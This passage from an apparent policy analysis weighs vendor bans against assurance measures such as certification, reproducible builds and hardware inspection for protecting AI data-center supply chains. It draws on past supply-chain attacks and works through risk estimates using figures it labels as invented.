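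Corrupting a supplier is also harder for an attacker than exploiting one of the many flaws that large systems already have. Schneider and Sherman point out that an attack through a supplier takes longer to prepare and is more likely to be discovered.

But they also give reasons to attack through a supplier. One change can reach every new unit, a well-hidden flaw stays available until the attacker needs it, and some systems can't be reached once they are installed. A well-isolated frontier cluster is one such system. Closing off remote attacks makes tampering before delivery relatively more attractive, so the record of attacks on ordinary networks may understate the danger to such a cluster.

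The best-developed framework for assurance comes from a working group that the Lawfare Institute convened with funding from Intel, which had no editorial control. *How Can One Know When To Trust Hardware and Software?* (Rosenzweig and Wittes, 2022) summarises the group's advice. It describes a trustworthy product as one that does what its user expects and nothing more. It advises buyers to look for openness about how the maker works, accountability when something goes wrong, and independent evaluation. It also recommends measuring a product's security directly, where possible, over relying on a rule about its maker.

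The framework gives bans some support too. One of its questions is what legal protection exists against improper interference with a product, and much the same question led governments to exclude Huawei. The group also accepts that nobody can reach a final verdict on a product, so buyers can only compare degrees of trustworthiness.

A buyer can sometimes avoid searching the whole product by having several parts do the same job. If a bad part can only stop working, one spare from another maker is enough. If it can produce false output, the buyer needs three parts to outvote one bad one, or 2*N* + 1 to outvote *N*. Voting is much more practical for cooling than for GPUs, because three temperature sensors from different makers cost little, while running every training job on three separate clusters would triple the cost.

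### Europe's certificates

Mobile operators already have a shared testing scheme, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by their trade association, the GSMA. Auditors review how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and laboratories then test individual products. Because the audit covers engineering processes, its result can apply to many products, according to GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2019). The GSMA accepts vendors from any country.

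Huawei's 5G equipment passed a standard set of tests in 2020, when the British centre's Oversight Board was still offering only limited assurance about the company. The results are compatible, because such tests can't find everything that inspectors find by reading source code for years. Commsrisk, a site about risks in the communications industry, also points out that the laboratory gives its report to the vendor, which decides whether customers may see it. A buyer should ask for the full report before giving the certificate any weight.

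Germany has required certification under its own version of the scheme since 1 January 2026. In June 2026, the American software company Mavenir (2026) announced that it had received the first German certificate for a critical part of the 5G core. The certificate covers one network function in one numbered release, so it becomes less useful to a buyer with each update unless someone tests the new release.

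### Europe's exclusions

The EU's 2020 5G toolbox is a set of non-binding measures that names no company. Its main parts, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Srbija treba da primeni preporuke za sajber bezbednost 5G mreže*, are stricter security requirements for operators, risk assessments of suppliers, limits on high-risk suppliers in key parts of the network, and less dependence on any one supplier. Governments applied it unevenly, as TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’* reports, and some left equipment in place because replacing it was expensive.

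In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to make such exclusions compulsory. Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026) reports that the proposal covers 18 sectors, including cloud services, semiconductors and electricity storage, so it could affect European AI data centers. Mobile operators would have 36 months after the EU published its list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' key components.

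Under the original proposal, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then classify suppliers controlled by that country as high-risk. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Companies might also have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. The Commission also wanted assurance. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) describes a streamlined certification process in the same package.

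Huawei objected to exclusion by country of origin "rather than factual evidence and technical standards". That objection is the argument for assurance, although Huawei's own record under inspection was poor.

In late November EU governments dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report summarised in TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. Regulators could still ban individual companies and would consider risks from foreign countries when assessing each sector. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that the EU could lose influence if it failed to name adversaries.

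The change makes the proposal weaker against tampering, because regulators who judge companies one at a time can easily fall behind, as American officials did with Sugon's offshoot Nettrix. But company-level decisions require regulators to explain why a particular supplier is dangerous, which gives an honest supplier a better chance to answer.

The law has not yet passed, and governments disagree about more than China. Several doubt that the EU has the legal power to make these decisions, since national security is the responsibility of member states. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G* reports that governments also want to adjust the 36-month deadline to the level of risk and the available alternatives. *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026) reports that Markéta Gregorová, the Parliament's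 lead lawmaker on the proposal, wants stronger certification and more involvement by member states in identifying suppliers.

Cost is another obstacle. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*, reports that removing Chinese telecoms equipment could cost up to $46 billion, about three times what the Commission suggested. This estimate may be high because it comes from the research arm of the GSMA, which represents the operators that would pay. But even a third of that sum would fund about 150 inspection centres for ten years, at $10 million a year each.

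### How attackers got in

Most of the best-documented attacks used Western companies' products. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into several large American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, in a campaign that became public in 2024, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers used stolen passwords and known flaws in American companies' equipment, including one that Cisco had fixed in 2018. The US restrictions on Huawei were irrelevant to this attack, but prompt patching would have made it harder.

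Volt Typhoon also broke into infrastructure operators' computers through flaws in Western products, apparently to prepare for sabotage. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had kept its access at some operators for at least five years.

The SolarWinds attack shows how assurance can fail. The attackers changed the software while SolarWinds was compiling it, so the stored source code stayed clean. About 18,000 customers received the signed update, which stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers' servers. A customer who read the source code or tested the update on an isolated server for a week would have found nothing. Rebuilding the software independently and comparing the result could have exposed the change.

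In December 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. One change added a secret password, disguised as a debugging message, that gave full control of the firewall. Another, dating from 2012, could let an attacker decrypt private connections. Outside researchers found the password within days, after comparing the old software with a corrected version. Nobody has publicly proved who made the changes. A ban on Chinese vendors wouldn't have kept out Juniper's firewalls, and Juniper's own checks had missed the earlier change for about three years.

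Attackers can also tamper with trusted brands' equipment during shipment. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked include a photograph of American agents opening a Cisco carton to install an implant before sending the equipment on to a foreign customer. Cisco later said it would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to decoy addresses.

Schneider and Sherman describe a related defence, in which a buyer orders from many suppliers and picks at random which machines to use. But this works only if every component is available from more than a few suppliers, so it does not work for a rack of NVIDIA GPUs.

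Soviet agents hid bugs in IBM typewriters bound for American diplomatic offices in the Soviet Union, probably while Soviet customs held the machines. The bugs transmitted what staff typed and went undetected from 1976 until 1984, when American specialists X-rayed the embassy's equipment. The specialists eventually found 16 altered typewriters. Only inspection could have helped, because the buyer had good reason to trust IBM and a ban on untrusted vendors would not have excluded it.

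The 2024 pager attack in Lebanon combined a false vendor with altered hardware. On 17 September thousands of pagers used by the armed group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said BAC Consulting in Budapest had made them under licence. The New York Times reported that BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence.

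A ban on Israeli companies would have missed the pagers, which had a Taiwanese brand and a Hungarian licensee, BAC. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport-style scanners, which did not detect the explosive inside the batteries. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025), a paper about the attack, describes malicious circuits as exceptionally difficult to detect once inside a device. Tracing the supplier might have worked better, because BAC had no factory.

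Bloomberg's disputed reports about Supermicro's boards and Huawei's update in Australia are too uncertain to support either side.

### Known attacks and hidden ones

The public record suggests that attackers rarely alter hardware. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, studied 24 supply chain attacks from January 2020 to early July 2021 and found that about two-thirds targeted suppliers' software code. Doctored devices do turn up occasionally, as in 2021, when criminals mailed fake hardware wallets, small devices that protect cryptocurrency, to customers of the French maker Ledger. But counts of hardware attacks that could support a reliable percentage are hard to find.

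A count of known attacks would also be biased towards those that are easier to find. Investigators can collect malicious software from many victims and compare copies, but finding a hardware implant may require someone to open the right machine. As an invented example, suppose investigators find half of all software attacks but only one in 20 hardware attacks. If they know of 95 software attacks and five hardware attacks, the true totals would be 190 and 100. Hardware would make up 5% of known attacks but about 34% of all attacks.

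This correction could also be far too large, because nobody knows either detection rate. A buyer should treat the public record as evidence that software attacks are common but not as a measure of how rare hardware attacks are.

### An estimate with invented numbers

The figures below are invented to show how to make the estimate, and a buyer should replace them with its own. "Risk" here means the expected loss from all four routes.

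| Route | Share of the risk | Proportion a vendor ban removes | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| Factory | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Shipment | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Remote | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| All routes | 100% | | 18.5 points |

The ban misses some of the vendor risk because banned companies have subsidiaries that regulators don't know about, and regulators are slow to list new firms. It reduces the risk of tampering at factories a little because it also excludes the banned companies' plants. It does nothing about diverted shipments or hackers.

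Some attackers who lose one route will try another. If half of the removed risk returns this way, the ban reduces total risk by only about 9%.

The figure of one half is a guess. The closest data come from ordinary crime. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, and found that crime had moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations. A state that wants one developer's model will probably be more persistent than a burglar. The US government disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers in early 2024, and by November the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the hackers were rebuilding it.

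Now suppose that the vendor route accounts for 60% of the risk, the factory for 12.5%, shipment for 7.5% and remote attack for 20%. The ban then removes about 49% of the risk, or 25% if half of the removed risk returns. These shares might fit a well-isolated cluster whose owner would otherwise buy Huawei switches and Inspur servers.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the first estimate of about 9%.

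| Assumption | Range tried | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor route's share of the risk | 5% to 60% | 3.5% to 25% |
| Removed risk that returns by another route | 80% to 20% | 3.7% to 15% |
| Ban's effect on the vendor route | 40% to 95% | 5% to 11% |
| Ban's effect on the factory route | 0% to 30% | 8% to 12% |

The vendor route's share of the tampering risk matters most. Each extra ten percentage points adds almost eight points to the risk removed, before counting any risk that returns. So a buyer should spend more effort working out how exposed it is to distrusted vendors than estimating precisely how well a ban works.

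A buyer that would never have bought from the banned companies gains much less from a ban. If the ban removes only 10% of its vendor risk, the total risk reduction falls from 18.5% to at most 4.5%, or about 2% once half of the removed risk returns. Many American developers are probably closer to this case, at least for servers and switches.

The percentage also depends on what counts as risk. Accidental flaws aren't strictly tampering, and if they account for 30 of the remote route's 40 points, excluding them reduces the total to 70. The same ban then removes 18.5 / 70, or about 26%, before any attackers change route. Anyone quoting a percentage for a ban should state which attacks the total includes.

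### Adding assurance

A package of assurance measures includes building firmware from source code, X-raying boards, sealing shipments, reinstalling firmware on arrival, fixing known flaws and isolating the cluster. We assume, again with invented figures, that it reduces the vendor risk by 30%, the factory risk by 50%, the shipment risk by 60% and the remote risk by 50%.

With the first set of shares, assurance alone removes 6 + 12.5 + 9 + 20 = 47.5% of the risk. When a buyer uses both a ban and assurance, assurance reduces the risk that the ban leaves. The vendor route, for example, then accounts for 20% × 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.8% of the original risk.

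| Measures | Vendor share 20% | After half returns | Vendor share 60% | After half returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | 18.5% | 9% | 49% | 25% |
| Assurance alone | 47.5% | 24% | 39% | 19% |
| Both | 60% | 30% | 73% | 36% |

A ban removes more risk than assurance when most of the risk comes from distrusted vendors, and less when the risk is spread across routes. Using both removes the most risk in either case. Assuming that half the risk returns is probably too pessimistic when both are used, because attackers would find every other route harder as well.

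The calculation also assumes that the ban and assurance fail independently. They may not, since a front company that can fool the buyer about its owners may also be good at hiding changes from inspectors.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attack by one of the four routes costs a developer $10 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million. After half the removed risk returns, the ban alone is worth about $18 million with the first set of shares and $49 million with the second. Using both measures is worth $60 million with the first set and $73 million with the second.

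Excluding Chinese transceivers from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs might cost $60 million, at least as much as a complete ban would be worth in either case. For the same money, the developer could X-ray every main board and employ 40 inspectors for three and a half years. A ban on distrusted cameras is much easier to justify.

### Which combination suits which equipment

A ban is most useful when a vendor can change the product after delivery and the buyer can get a good substitute. Buyers have to rely more on assurance when there are few other makers, and assurance is easier when the product can't change after delivery.

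| | Good substitutes available | Few substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor can change it after delivery** | Ban distrusted makers and inspect the rest: management controllers, traffic cards, battery-management systems, cameras | Accept the maker, check identity and firmware, and limit what a bad part could do: GPUs, some transceivers |
| **Fixed after delivery** | Test samples and ban only makers with poor records: capacitors, brackets, pipes | Accept a distrusted maker only after independent tests: high-layer main boards |

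The amount of assurance should also depend on how much harm a part could do. A management controller needs source-code review and a reproducible build, while a camera needs only a separate network and a changed password.

The owner should pay to isolate power and cooling equipment and to encrypt the transceivers' links before paying extra to exclude a maker. A complete ban on distrusted transceivers is worth considering only if the price difference is small or the links can't be encrypted.

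A small developer that can't afford inspectors will have to rely more on bans. It can reject vendors whose firmware engineers answer to a hostile state, then use the cheapest assurance measures on everything else, starting with patching promptly, changing passwords and setting up a separate management network. Those measures would also have helped against Salt Typhoon, which no vendor ban would have stopped.
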